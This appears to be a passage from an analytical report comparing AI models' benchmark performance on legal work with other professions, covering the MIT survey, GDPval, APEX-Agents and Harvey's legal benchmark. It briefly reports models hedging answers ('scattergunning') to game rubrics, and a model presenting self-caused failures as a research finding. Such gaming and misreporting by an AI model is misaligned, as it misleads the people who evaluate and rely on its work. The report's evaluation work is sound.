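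The screen also affects what the gap implies for workers. Murray infers from the survey's range of success rates that workers in some fields will have longer to adapt than those in others. That may be true, but the gap doesn't show that mechanics have less time than lawyers, because mechanics would still have to do the repairs even if a model wrote perfect repair estimates. Bove (2026), in *MIT created duplicate AI workers to tackle thousands of different tasks*, describes the result more carefully, as lower success in skilled legal and IT roles than on the text-based tasks of construction and maintenance jobs.

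### How much of the gap is about law

Other professional families also scored well below repair. The table shows their success rates, from the July version of the paper, and the shares of tasks that passed the screen, from the March version.

| Job family | Success rate (7 or more) | Share of tasks that passed the screen |
|---|---|---|
| Legal | 49.8% | 85% |
| Life, physical and social science | 54.8% | 85% |
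| Architecture and engineering | 55.1% | 84% |
| Computer and mathematical | 55.6% | 94% |
| Business and financial operations | 55.6% | 93% |
| Management | 56.0% | 91% |
| Healthcare practitioners and technical | 64.9% | 62% |
| Installation, maintenance and repair | 69.0% | 29% |

The five families from science to management average 55.4%, which is 13.6 points below repair and 5.6 points above law. So about 70% of the gap between repair and law is a gap between repair and professional work in general. An explanation specific to law would only have to account for the other 5.6 points, which are within the worst-case margin of error for the legal figure.

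Across all 22 families in the March data, those with a larger share of tasks that passed the screen tended to have lower success rates (a correlation of about -0.79). Construction (18% passed) and production (26%) had success rates of 71.0% and 68.6%, similar to repair. A straight line through the 22 points predicts a gap of about 12 points between law and repair, a little under half of the actual 26-point gap. Law falls about 10 points below the line, further than any other family. However, the March sample had only about 50 legal graders, so its legal figure could be off by as much as 14 points.

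At least two things probably contribute to this correlation. First, the screen leaves mainly routine records and estimates in the manual families. Second, GPT-5 wrote the scenarios, and Mertens and colleagues told it to match the difficulty to an experienced worker in the occupation and to the education and training the occupation usually requires. For blue-collar and vocational roles, they told it to use plain language, avoid scientific detail, and keep straightforward vocational tasks short.

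These instructions are sensible for a survey that wants realistic tasks, but they make legal scenarios harder in absolute terms. A lawyer's scenario has to challenge someone with seven years of study after high school, while a mechanic's has to challenge someone whose main expertise is in work that the screen removed. Language models are trained on text about both jobs, and their scores aren't adjusted for this difference in difficulty. The survey measures how often models meet each occupation's own standard, so the higher rate in repair partly reflects an easier standard for repair paperwork.

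Low tolerance for error doesn't seem enough on its own to explain legal work's lower score. Errors in healthcare can injure people, yet healthcare practitioners accepted 64.9% of answers, compared with 60.0% across the survey. The comparison is imperfect because the screen removed 38% of healthcare practitioners' tasks and probably left more patient instructions and records than diagnoses.

### What the test conditions did to legal answers

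The models could not search case law, had no client file, had to stay within 700 words, and received all the facts in the prompt. These conditions could matter more in law than in repair.

#### No way to look up the law

The lack of search is the most likely of the four to have hurt legal answers. It resulted from a mismatch in the survey's design. When GPT-5 checked whether a scenario relied on missing information, it was instructed not to count anything a model could know from training or find by searching online. But the prompt for the models that answered the scenarios contains only the occupation, the task, the scenario and some formatting rules, with no mention of a search tool.

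The scenario for a repair estimate can state the price of the parts, the hours and the tax rate, which leaves only arithmetic and clear writing. A legal opinion depends on statutes and court decisions that differ between states, change over time and don't fit in a 150-word scenario. If the scenario describes a tenant in Ohio whose landlord has kept the deposit, a model without search has to remember Ohio's rule. It may instead give the rule of a larger state, or one that the legislature has since amended, and it may invent a case to support its answer. Bove mentions a law firm that apologized publicly after citations invented by AI appeared in a bankruptcy filing.

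The model could also avoid wrong citations by citing nothing, but graders may dislike that too. One low-scoring answer that Mertens and colleagues publish is a weekend staff schedule for a hotel. It includes a claim that the schedule complies with the labor budget and rest rules, but no total of the hours. The high-scoring answer shows every shift. A legal memo that refers to "applicable state law" without naming a statute has the same weakness as the low-scoring schedule.

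How much the lack of search lowered the legal score depends on whether graders looked anything up. An invented case doesn't lower the score if the grader doesn't check it, and a participant scoring five answers for a research website has little reason to spend an hour in a legal database. Lack of search could therefore have made legal answers much worse without lowering their scores nearly as much.

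#### The 700-word limit

The 700-word limit seems to put legal tasks at a disadvantage, because a legal brief is normally much longer than that, while a repair estimate is normally shorter. GPT-5's instructions for writing scenarios also allowed for good answers of up to three pages, which is more than 700 words when single-spaced.

But the models rarely came close to the length limit. According to Mertens and colleagues, 84% of answers were under 600 words. The prompt may still have lowered scores, because it also asked for shorter answers where possible, and a model may have left out an exception or a counterargument to comply. If the limit were lowering scores much, it should lower them more on tasks that take a lawyer three days than on tasks that take half an hour, but legal success rates didn't fall with task length. The sample was small, though, so a real effect is still possible.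 At the lower end of the interval for the legal slope, -0.32, the success rate would drop from 50% to about 37% between a half-hour task and a 25-hour one.

#### Facts already in the prompt

The tasks are designed to supply the facts in a scenario instead of a client file. A model can't consult the emails, the signed lease or the notes from the first interview, but it doesn't need to, because the scenario contains everything GPT-5 judged necessary for an answer.

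Supplying the relevant facts in the prompt probably raises the legal scores, because deciding which facts in a file matter can be the hardest part of the job. For example, the tenant's third email might contain an agreement to let the landlord keep the money. Repair scenarios also make the task easier by stating what is wrong with the car, which a mechanic normally has to find by inspecting it. It is hard to judge from the published data which family of tasks benefits more. If models had to start from the raw file, the legal rate could well fall below 49.8%, so the test conditions may have raised the legal score as much as they lowered it.

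### Stricter graders, or graders who disagree

Participants rated each answer as a hypothetical manager would, so the scores reflect each field's own standards. A law partner might send back a memo because one date is wrong, while a repair shop manager might accept an estimate with a small rounding error. Two answers of equal quality could therefore get a 6 in law and a 7 in repair, and only the 7 counts as a success.

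If legal tasks scored lower than installation and repair tasks because law has stricter standards, the gap doesn't measure how well models handle legal material. The legal score is still useful to law firms, because an answer that a partner would send back isn't usable as delivered, even if a manager in another field would accept it.

Disagreement among graders is a separate problem from strictness. Some legal questions have no answer that all competent lawyers would accept. One of lawyers' tasks, according to O\*NET OnLine, is examining legal data to decide whether a lawsuit is advisable, and two experienced litigators can give opposite advice on the same facts. A grader who would have settled may mark down a good memo that recommends going to trial. Repair estimates leave less room for disagreement because a grader can check whether the labor and parts add up.

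The survey didn't measure this disagreement, but it is possible to work out how much it could matter. Suppose that graders misjudge a fraction *e* of answers at random, accepting bad ones and rejecting good ones equally often. If the true success rate is *p*, the rate that researchers observe is

$$p(1-e) + (1-p)e$$

Random grading errors pull every success rate toward 50%. In GDPval, human graders agreed with one another 71% of the time across all occupations, which is about what we would expect if each grader independently erred 18% of the time. This is only a rough guide, because GDPval graders chose between two documents. Suppose the true success rate were 69% for both legal and repair tasks. If legal graders erred 18% of the time and repair graders never did, the observed legal rate would be 62%. Grading errors would then explain 7 of the 19 points, even under assumptions that favor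 this explanation. To produce the whole gap, legal graders would have had to do no better than chance.

Random grading would also flatten the relationship between success and task length, so very noisy grading would produce a success rate of about 50% and a slope near zero. But repair tasks also have a slope near zero, with a success rate of 69%, so noise isn't needed to explain a flat slope. Unlike noise, systematically strict grading could explain any share of the gap, and the published figures can't rule it out.

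### Tests that would separate the explanations

Most of the explanations predict a lower intercept for law, so the published curves can't be used to distinguish between them. Experiments that change one condition at a time could show which explanations hold.

| Explanation | Effect on the legal curve | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Easier tasks survived the screen in repair | Lower intercept than repair | Compare legal and repair tasks with similar predicted time savings |
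| Legal answers contain more points that can ruin them | Lower intercept (larger N<sub>0d</sub>) | Have experts count the critical points in each scenario, then compare scenarios with equal counts |
| Models can't look up the law | Lower intercept (smaller ν<sub>d</sub>) | Give the same models the same scenarios with and without legal search |
| The word limit cuts long answers short | Steeper downward slope | Remove the limit for a random half of the scenarios |
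| Supplied facts flatter the models | Higher intercept | Replace the scenario with the raw file, including irrelevant documents |
| Legal graders are stricter | Lower intercept | Mix answers by working lawyers and mechanics into the blind ratings |
| Legal graders disagree | Rate closer to 50% and flatter slope | Have several people grade each answer |

Mixing human answers in with the models' answers would probably be the most informative of the new experiments. If graders accept 90% of mechanics' estimates but only 70% of lawyers' memos, most of the gap comes from a stricter standard for legal work. If they accept about 90% of both, the models are worse at legal tasks than at repair paperwork, relative to the people who do them.

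Mertens and colleagues could run some checks on data they already have. During screening, GPT-4 sorted tasks into bands of predicted time savings (10–25%, 25–50%, 50–75% and above 75%), so they could compare legal and repair answers within each band. They could also compare legal and repair tasks that participants rated as similarly difficult. Because the legal family includes title examiners as well as lawyers, a breakdown by occupation would show whether clerical legal tasks score closer to 69% than to 50%. But with about 120 legal scenarios, each comparison would rest on a few dozen cases at most.

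The distribution of scores would help show whether legal tasks scored lower because graders were strict or because the answers were poor. A 6 on the survey's scale means an answer needs only minor edits. If strictness is the main cause, many legal answers should have a 6, and the gap with installation and repair tasks should shrink when 6 counts as a success. If the models got the law wrong, more answers should be at 4 or below, and the gap should persist.

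The quickest way to learn why legal answers scored lower may be to read the graders' comments. For the low-scoring answers that Mertens and colleagues publish, graders gave reasons such as factual errors, missed steps and confusing presentation. Better access to legal sources should raise the score if the comments on rejected legal answers mostly concern wrong or missing law, but it would help much less if they mostly concern vague advice.

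## Tests across professions: AI output against experts' work

Legal answers may have scored low in the MIT survey because legal graders are strict. If so, comparing AI output with human work should narrow the gap between law and other fields, since a strict grader would mark down a lawyer's memo too. OpenAI's GDPval makes this comparison for 44 occupations. Most newer tests leave out the human work and score models against experts' rubrics. That makes it cheaper to test each new model, but the scores then depend on how hard the experts made the tasks in each field.

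### GDPval: blind comparison with a professional's work

Patwardhan and colleagues began with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. In each sector they chose the occupations with the highest total pay, provided that at least 60% of the work was digital. The list includes lawyers, software developers, registered nurses and mechanical engineers.

The professionals who built the tasks had 14 years' experience on average, and some came from large law firms such as Kirkland & Ellis and White & Case. The full set has 1,320 tasks, 30 per occupation, but the published results come from a subset of 220, five per occupation.

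Each model attempted all 220 tasks three times, and three experts compared each attempt with the professional's version. In 2025 the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of the comparisons. The win rate of OpenAI's own models had risen quickly, from 12.5% for GPT-4o to 39.0% for GPT-5. All of these models are now more than a year old, so the scores are a historical baseline.

Patwardhan and colleagues show the win rate for lawyers only in a chart, without giving the number. They write only that some occupations had low win rates for every model, while in others several models came close to parity. Five tasks, with nine comparisons each per model, are too few to rank lawyers among 44 occupations. At a win rate of 40%, the 95% margin of error would be about 14 percentage points if all 45 comparisons were independent, and about 43 points if the nine comparisons for each task always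 came out the same way.

The results by file type are more useful for law. GPT-5 did best on plain text, but every model had low win rates there. Claude Opus 4.1 did best on all the other file types, such as PDFs, spreadsheets and slides, and experts particularly liked its formatting and layout. Good design may help a slide deck win a comparison, while a plain-text document offers little to judge except its content. If that explains the difference, AI may do worse on legal memos than on slides. However, Patwardhan and colleagues note that the occupations that produce plain text also differ from those that produce slides, so the format may not be the cause.

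In GDPval, AI's win rates were highest on tasks of up to two hours and fell steadily as tasks got longer. GDPval's long tasks require the complete work product, so this is some evidence that the 700-word limit made the MIT survey understate how much AI's performance falls as tasks get longer.

#### Many of the losing outputs were usable

AI output can lose to a professional's work and still be good enough to use, so a win rate can be much lower than a success rate like the one in the MIT survey.

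Patwardhan and colleagues asked additional experts to rate GPT-5 outputs that had lost to a professional's work. The experts most often rated them "acceptable but subpar", meaning usable but weaker than the professional's. About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", and in 23% the expert judged the model's output to be better.

GPT-5 had a win rate of 39%, so it lost at most 61% of its comparisons. If 29% of those losses were unfit for use, then about 18% of all its outputs were unfit and roughly 82% were at least acceptable. The 82% isn't comparable with the 60.0% in the MIT survey, because it covers all occupations and "acceptable" output may still need edits.

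Experts rated about 3% of the losing outputs catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong. That is around one in fifty of all outputs, and a law firm would probably care more about this rate than about the win rate.

#### What GDPval leaves out

GDPval gives the model one attempt and no chance to ask questions. Its prompts contain the full context, including where to find particular data in the files and how to approach the problem. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the prompts to 42% of their original length on average, GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context. A partner's request to an associate is often closer to these shortened prompts.

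They also excluded tasks that need personally identifiable information, proprietary software or extensive tacit knowledge. In law, this rules out most real client files and the subscription databases lawyers use to check whether a case is still good law. However, OpenAI's models could search the web, unlike the models in the MIT survey.

### Newer scores on the GDPval tasks

Artificial Analysis, a firm that benchmarks AI models, runs its own version of the test. In Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*, models use a web browser and a command line to complete the tasks, and blind comparisons set one model's output against another's. The results become Elo ratings, a system that originated in chess. On the usual Elo scale, the chance that model A beats model B depends on the difference between their ratings:

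$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(R_A - R_B)/400}}$$

In late November 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 led Artificial Analysis's leaderboard with a rating of 1866, ahead of Meta's Muse Wonder Full (1857) and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro (1856). The margins of error are about 26 points, so the three are effectively tied. Artificial Analysis fixes DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's rating at 1600, and by the rating formula Opus 5.5 should beat that model about 82% of the time. The leaderboard can't show whether models have overtaken lawyers, because it doesn't rate any professionals, and it doesn't separate legal tasks from the rest.

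Mercor, a company that sells expert-written data for training and testing AI, also runs GDPval. Its *APEX Benchmarks* lists a score of 88.3% for Opus 5.5. According to Mercor's *Benchmarking methodology*, this is the average mark an AI judge gives the output on 213 of the tasks. It can't be compared with the 47.6%, which is a win rate.

Mercor has written 132 new tasks in the style of the 220 that OpenAI published in 2025. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 86.6% on the original tasks but 68.7% on the new ones, and Opus 5.5 scored 75.8% on the new ones. The new tasks may be harder. Because the originals are public, developers may also have trained their models on them or on close imitations, in which case the higher scores overstate how well the models handle unfamiliar work.

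### APEX-Agents: law beside banking and consulting

Mercor's APEX-Agents is the most direct comparison of law with other professional services. It tests AI agents, which are language models that work in steps and can use tools such as search, files or email. *APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026) describes tasks created by investment banking analysts, management consultants and corporate lawyers, each of which would take a professional one to two hours. The agents work in simulated projects, which Mercor calls worlds. The original version had 160 tasks per profession and 33 worlds averaging over 160 files each, according to Epoch AI's *APEX-Agents*. Agents therefore have to find the relevant facts themselves, whereas the MIT survey and GDPval mostly supplied them.

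Mercor's *Best AI models for corporate lawyer agents* gives an example in which an agent must calculate the maximum liability of two companies under the Oil Pollution Act, a US law on oil spills, after an incident involving a ship. It must then write a memo on which company owes more. The agent needs a claim summary, the legal authority and a survey of the ship. The rubric's three criteria are the exact figure for each company ($56,709,300 for one of them) and the conclusion that the two are equal.

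GPT-6 Astra met 88.9% of the criteria on the law tasks on average, but met all of them on only 73.4% of the tasks. That is close to the rate expected if errors were independent and every rubric had three criteria, like the example, which would be 0.889<sup>3</sup>, or about 70%.

Vidgen and colleagues report that the best all-pass rates in January 2026 were 27.3% in banking, 25.9% in law and 22.7% in consulting. With 160 tasks per profession, each rate has a margin of error of almost seven points, so these results don't reliably rank the three professions.

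#### Why the scores rose so quickly

The best overall score rose from 24.0% in January to 84.2% by November. Models improved a great deal, but Mercor also changed the test. *Introducing APEX-Agents 1.1* (Bennett, Vidgen and colleagues, 2026) reports that some models had been "scattergunning", or giving several answers to a question that had only one. The rubrics checked only whether the correct information was present, so a memo that offered three liability figures could pass if one was right.

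In the September revision, Mercor kept 80 tasks per profession, told models not to hedge and gave no credit for hedged answers. Its experts also audited the tasks to make sure that each had a single correct answer and that the files contained the necessary information. Bennett and colleagues say that clearer tasks raised scores overall. They also ran models four times on each task. GPT-6 Astra was the most consistent, succeeding in all four attempts on 56.3% of tasks.

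Mercor's new rule that each question must have one correct answer suits banking, where an analyst normally picks one set of numbers. In law, the right answer is often "it depends", because courts disagree or the contract is ambiguous. The rule excluded questions on which two good lawyers would reasonably differ, such as whether to settle.

Mercor sells tasks like those in the test, which is another reason for caution. In February, Foody, Vidgen and colleagues (2026) reported that a model trained on almost 2,000 of Mercor's cases had taken first place in corporate law, with an all-pass rate of 26.6%. This shows that training on similar tasks raises the score. Some of the later rise could come from the same kind of training, which may or may not carry over to a firm's own matters.

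#### Law's place in Mercor's tests

Law has the lowest top score on the November leaderboard in Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Agents*, at 76.7%, compared with 95.3% in consulting and 86.9% in banking. Mercor doesn't label the metric next to these scores, but they are probably all-pass rates, since the best law agent had already averaged 88.9% on partial credit.

The same version of Gemini 4 Neon scored 95.3% in consulting and 74.1% in law, so the gap isn't due to different models leading in different fields. If repeated attempts at a task add no information, each profession has 80 independent results, and the 18.6-point gap between the best scores in consulting and law has a margin of error of about 10 points. The 10.2-point gap between banking and law has a margin of about 12 points, so it could be due to chance.

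The order is different with partial credit. The best average was 88.9% on Mercor's page for corporate lawyer agents, compared with 84.7% on its *Best AI models for management consulting agents*.

Models did better still in law on APEX-1, Mercor's test of single text answers with no simulated project. In December 2025, Mercor (2025) reported best average scores of 77.9% in law, 65.5% in medicine, 64% in consulting and 63.0% in banking. By September 2026, the best law score had risen less than a point, to 78.7%, according to Mercor's *Best AI models for Big Law associates*.

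### Tests with harder rubrics

*JobBench* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tests AI on tasks that workers want to hand over. The researchers, mostly at US universities, started from a survey in which more than 1,500 workers rated how much they would like AI to take over each of their duties, then built 130 tasks across 35 occupations. Each task comes with a folder of reference files, some of which conflict, and the average task has 35.6 criteria.

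The criteria form chains, and the model gets credit for a chain only if it meets every criterion in it. The score for a task *t* is

$$s_t = \frac{\sum_r w_r z_r}{\sum_r w_r}$$

where $w_r$ is the weight of chain *r*, and $z_r$ is 1 if the model meets all of its criteria and 0 otherwise. A legal chain might require the date of an accident, the state's time limit for suing and the resulting deadline. A model that reached the right deadline from the wrong time limit would get nothing for that chain. This standard falls between partial credit and the all-pass rate.

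The best of 36 setups, Claude Opus 4.7 running in Anthropic's Claude Code software, scored 45.9% on the harder half of the tasks. Anthropic has since released Opus 5 and Opus 5.5. Li and colleagues don't report a separate score for law because they combined it with sales, science and education, which also had few tasks. Opus 4.7 scored 46.3% on this combined group, close to its overall score. They also kept only tasks on which the agents together, over many attempts, had passed more than 90% of the rubric. This shows that the tasks are possible, but it excludes any that were beyond all the agents.

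GDPx, from the research firm SemiAnalysis, is harder. It has 206 tasks in 11 fields where its makers expect AI to be most valuable, including law, finance and chip design. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) report that GPT-6.2 Astra had the top score, 19.3%. Safety filters blocked some models on some tasks, which lowered their scores. Kan and colleagues call the legal and finance tasks "extremely difficult", and they replaced the usual pass/fail grading on those tasks with partial credit to compare the models more clearly.

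Artificial Analysis has also moved its main index toward harder tests. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the index now leaves out GDPval-AA and the company's own version of APEX-Agents. The knowledge-work score depends mostly on AA-Briefcase, a set of 91 tasks from simulated projects that last several weeks and involve thousands of emails, chat threads and data files. According to The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*, Claude Fable 5 had the highest score when the test was new, but it met every criterion on only 3% of the tasks. AA-Briefcase covers general business work, so it has no score for law.

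### Epoch AI's test of its own work

Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks progress in AI, tested models on its employees' work. The standard was whether Epoch would accept the result from a member of staff. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe the October version of the test, in which six models attempted 11 tasks that ranged from designing graphics to drafting short research articles.

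In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, meeting 65% of the rubric items on average. They still count this as failure, because Epoch would have rejected or revised every output had an employee submitted it. They add that 65% doesn't mean the models are 65% of the way to automating the work, because the items the models missed may be the hardest.

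In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other AI models and capped their responses at so short a length that 22% of the runs gave no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. A junior lawyer could make a similar mistake by searching the wrong database and reporting that no precedent exists. A reviewer can catch this kind of error only by checking the work behind the conclusion.

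Epoch repeated the test in November with newer models. None of the six models met its employee standard on any task, according to *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026). Two Claude models reached the level of a contractor on one task, the analysis of a data center. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark results.

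The result of zero is partly due to how Epoch selects its tasks. Before the October report, Hong and colleagues removed a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If Epoch drops each task that models learn to do, models will keep failing the remaining tasks even as they take over more of the work.

Epoch's test includes no legal work, but it is relevant to law because it shows how strict an employer's standard can be. Models from 2025 won or tied nearly half of their comparisons with professionals on GDPval's tasks. A year later, much stronger models failed every one of Epoch's tasks, where the judges were colleagues who knew what the work was for.

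### Where law ranks in each test

| Test | Standard for the score | Law compared with | Score for law | Law's place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT survey, July 2026 | Worker finds it usable without edits | 21 other job families | 49.8% (average of 41 models) | Last |
| GDPval, 2025 | Expert prefers it to a professional's work, or calls a tie | 43 other occupations | Chart only | Five tasks, too few to rank |
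| APEX-1, December 2025 | Average share of rubric met | Medicine, consulting, banking | 77.9% (best model) | First |
| APEX-Agents, January 2026 | Every criterion met | Banking, consulting | 25.9% (best model) | Second, nearly level |
| APEX-Agents, November 2026 | Probably every criterion met | Banking, consulting | 76.7% (best model) | Last |
| JobBench, 2026 | Weighted share of chains met in full | 9 other occupation groups | Combined with three other groups | No rank |
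| GDPx, November 2026 | Pass or fail in law and finance | 10 other fields | 19.3% across all 11 fields (best model) | Among the hardest |
| GDPval-AA, November 2026 | Rating against other models | No breakdown by occupation | None | No rank |
| Epoch AI, November 2026 | Acceptable from an employee | No legal tasks | None | No rank |

Part of the disagreement comes from the choice of fields. Most of the job families that scored much higher than law in the MIT survey were manual ones, for which the survey covered only the paperwork, and none of the benchmarks with a legal score includes these. The survey also suggests a small gap when law is compared only with banking and consulting, since the family that includes management consultants scored less than six points above law.

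Law's ranking also depends on the scoring rule. Law came first on APEX-1, which gave partial credit, and on APEX-Agents the best law agent had a higher average score than the best consulting agent. Law came last when the scoring rule probably required an answer to meet every criterion. We would expect this if models usually get most of a legal answer right but miss one point. That can't be the whole explanation, though, because law was level with the other two professions under the strict rule in January.

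More fundamentally, some rubrics are harder to satisfy than others, so scores from different fields aren't directly comparable. Mercor's lawyers and consultants wrote their tasks separately, and the published scores don't show how often a lawyer or a consultant would meet every criterion under the same conditions. If corporate lawyers met every criterion on 80% of the law tasks and consultants did so on 99% of theirs, scores of 76.7% and 95.3% would put the models almost equally far behind the professionals in both fields. If lawyers also reached 99%, the models would be much further behind in law. GDPval avoids this problem by comparing models with professionals in the same field, but it would need many more than five legal tasks to rank law reliably.

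## Strict benchmarks of legal research, drafting and client representation

Tests that cover only law can't show how well AI does legal work compared with other professional work, but they contain many more legal tasks, and some show which requirements the models missed. The best models now score about 88% on short legal questions but meet every requirement on only about 27% of assignments that come with a client file.

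### Short legal questions

LegalBench is a collection of legal reasoning tasks that researchers published in 2023. The model answers each question in a single turn, usually within seconds, and doesn't have to look anything up. On October 1, 2026, Claude Fable 5 had the top score, 88.6%, on the LegalBench leaderboard run by Vals AI, a company that tests AI models. The best score in early 2023 was roughly 64%, according to *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (Zhang, Esposito and Yang, 2026).

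Most of this gain came early. GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 86.0%, only 2.5 points below the current leader. The questions that models still get wrong may be unusually hard, or some may have debatable answers, but the overall scores don't show which.

A high score on LegalBench is a poor predictor of performance on longer legal work. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview ranks fourth on LegalBench with 87.4%, but it fully answers only 20.7% of questions on Legal Research Bench (described below), where it has to find the law itself. Models can now do most isolated legal reasoning, so the harder parts seem to be finding the right material and leaving nothing out.

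### Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark

Harvey, which sells AI tools to law firms, released its Legal Agent Benchmark in May 2026. It has 1,250 tasks in 24 practice areas and more than 75,000 rubric criteria. *Open-Sourcing Harvey's Long Horizon Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026) describes each task as modeled on the way a partner gives work to an associate. The agent gets an instruction of about fifty words and a client file that mixes relevant and irrelevant documents, and has to produce a document that a partner could review.

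One example involves the $458 million sale of a fictional software company. Some of the company's contracts give the other party certain rights if the company is sold. The agent must find these change-of-control clauses among the deal documents, assess the risk of each, and draft a memo for the deal team and the board. The rubric has 57 criteria covering nine legal issues that Harvey planted in the file. One criterion requires the memo to state that an exclusive license stops being exclusive after the sale, and another requires it to give the total financial exposure.

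A task counts as complete only if the output meets every criterion. The example is typical in size. *Parthenon Law* (Geng and Liu, 2026) ran the whole public set and found a median of 57 criteria and seven source documents per task.

Harvey sells legal agents, so it has a commercial interest in the results. After the first tests, it concluded that no single model is enough for legal work, which favors its business. It also designed the rubrics so that developers can use them to train models, and has since trained its own model, Tenet, for long legal tasks. Outside groups have run the benchmark too, so Harvey isn't the only source of results.

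#### The rise from 7% to 27%

*Initial Results on Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026) reports a best score of 7.1%, by Claude Opus 4.7, which cost about $51 and took 22 minutes per task. Zhang and colleagues report that the best score on a Vals AI leaderboard was about 25% by October. On November 19, Gemini 4 Argon led Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* with 27.1% at $10.55 per task, while Meta's Muse Ember scored 25.0% at $0.12 per task.

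Models have clearly improved, but these figures don't reliably show by how much. Harvey ran the May test itself, and Vals AI ran the later ones. No model was tested in both May and November, so the results can't show how much of the rise comes from changes to the test. Vals AI also warns that its November scores aren't comparable with its earlier ones.

All-pass scoring can be fragile. Among other changes before the November run, Harvey removed 17 criteria that were impossible to satisfy. One such criterion makes a whole task impossible to pass, so if each had been in a different task, 17 of the 120 tasks (14%) would have been impossible for any model or lawyer to pass.

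The software around the model also affects the score. Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed 5.4% of tasks in Harvey's run and 11.8% when Geng and Liu ran it in Anthropic's Claude Code, though the two runs used different sets of tasks. Artificial Analysis runs its own version of the benchmark, which also fails any answer containing important made-up facts. The top scorer on that version in November, OpenAI's Astra for Law 6.2, passed 20.8%.

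The November test is also small, with 120 tasks. Gemini 4 Argon passed about 32 of them, so its score has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points either way, and the order of the top few models isn't reliable.

#### What the agents get wrong

Geng and Liu sorted the errors that GPT-5.5 made across the public tasks. The model failed 20.2% of all criteria. Missing facts and wrong numbers or dates accounted for about 40% of these failures, and misuse of legal rules for only about 10%. The mix was similar in every practice area. These shares are rough because a script did the sorting and put about a quarter of the errors in a residual category.

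This is some evidence that legal tasks scored low in the MIT survey more because legal answers contain many points where an error can ruin them than because models know little law. However, Harvey's rubrics check many facts, deadlines and dollar amounts, so we would expect errors of that kind to be common.

Grupen and colleagues also compared how the agents worked. Agents that checked their draft and then revised it had an all-pass rate 1.5 points higher on average, while those that did no review scored 1.2 points lower. These differences are large given that the best model passes 7.1% of tasks. But Opus 4.7 checked its work more than other models did, so some of the difference may be because better models check more.

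### How reliable a model must be to pass 57 criteria

Suppose a model meets each of *n* criteria with probability *p*, and its errors are independent. The all-pass rate *A* and the reliability it requires are then

$$A = p^n, \qquad p = A^{1/n}$$

For a task with 57 criteria, this gives:

| All-pass rate | Required reliability on each criterion | Average number of criteria missed |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 95.4% | 2.6 |
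| 30% | 97.9% | 1.2 |
| 50% | 98.8% | 0.7 |
| 90% | 99.8% | 0.1 |

A model that passes 7% of tasks would therefore meet each criterion more than 95% of the time. To pass 30% of tasks, it would have to cut its error rate per criterion by a little more than half, from 4.6% to 2.1%.

There is a simple rule behind this. If *q* is the error rate on each criterion and is small, then

$$A = (1-q)^n \approx e^{-nq}$$

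so halving *q* replaces the all-pass rate with its square root. Starting from 7%, successive halvings give about 26%, 51%, 72% and 85%. The all-pass rate can therefore stay near zero for a long time while models improve steadily, and then rise quickly. The jump from 7% to 27% in six months looks dramatic, but it takes only one halving of the error rate.

Real errors aren't independent. Gemini 4 Argon met 96.3% of the criteria in the November run. With independent errors, its all-pass rate would have been about 12%, but it was 27.1%. Sonnet 4.6 met 82.8% in Geng and Liu's run and should almost never have passed a task, yet it passed 11.8% of them. Its errors must be concentrated in some of the tasks. Models can therefore reach a given all-pass rate while meeting a lower average share of criteria than the table suggests.

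For the same reason, a higher average doesn't guarantee a higher all-pass rate. Geng and Liu's Parthenon system adds checking tools and written procedures to an existing model. With it, Sonnet 4.6 went from meeting 82.8% of criteria to 90.2%, but its all-pass rate rose only from 11.8% to 12.0%. GPT-5.5 went from 79.8% to 89.9% of criteria, and its all-pass rate rose from 3.8% to 11.0%. Parthenon's library holds 1,251 procedures, the same as the number of tasks Geng and Liu ran, so these gains may not carry over fully to new work.

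The reliability a model needs on each criterion also depends on how finely the experts divide the rubric. If they split "gives the correct deadline" into separate criteria for the date, the rule and the calculation, the model has to pass each criterion more often to reach the same all-pass rate. The all-pass rate doesn't change, because the answer still has to get the same things right.

### Legal Research Bench

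Unlike Harvey's tasks, which supply the documents, *Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can find the law themselves. Fifteen practicing attorneys, averaging 15 years' experience, wrote and reviewed 413 questions about US law, each with a model answer, a list of sources and a rubric. Each question took about four hours of attorney time to build. The agents could search the web and a database of court opinions, read the documents they found, and work for up to three hours.

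In one question, a Virginia trucking company has leased two refrigerated trailers through a finance company. The compressors fail, the manufacturer goes bankrupt, and the lease says the payments are unconditional. The company wants to know whether it can stop paying and whether the finance company is responsible for the trailers.

An answer is correct only if it meets every criterion and its citations are valid. Claude Opus 4.8 failed the trailer question because it missed one of the 12 criteria, though it cited eight valid authorities. Kimi K2.6 met all 12 but failed because it cited no authority.

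#### Why the published scores differ

The best model in the paper, Opus 4.8, answered 42.9% of questions fully correctly. Zhang and colleagues report higher best scores, 48% in July 2026 and 55% in October, from Vals AI's live leaderboard, which includes newer models.

Gemini 4 Carbon led Vals AI's *Legal Research Bench* leaderboard on November 5, with 55.8%. Opus 4.8 scored 43.8%, almost the same as in the paper, so newer models account for nearly all of the difference from the paper's results. The rest probably comes from the choice of questions. The paper used all 413, while the leaderboard scores are consistent with a set of 208, the size of the paper's test set. For example, 91 correct answers out of 208 is 43.75%, which rounds to Opus 4.8's score.

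#### What happens without search

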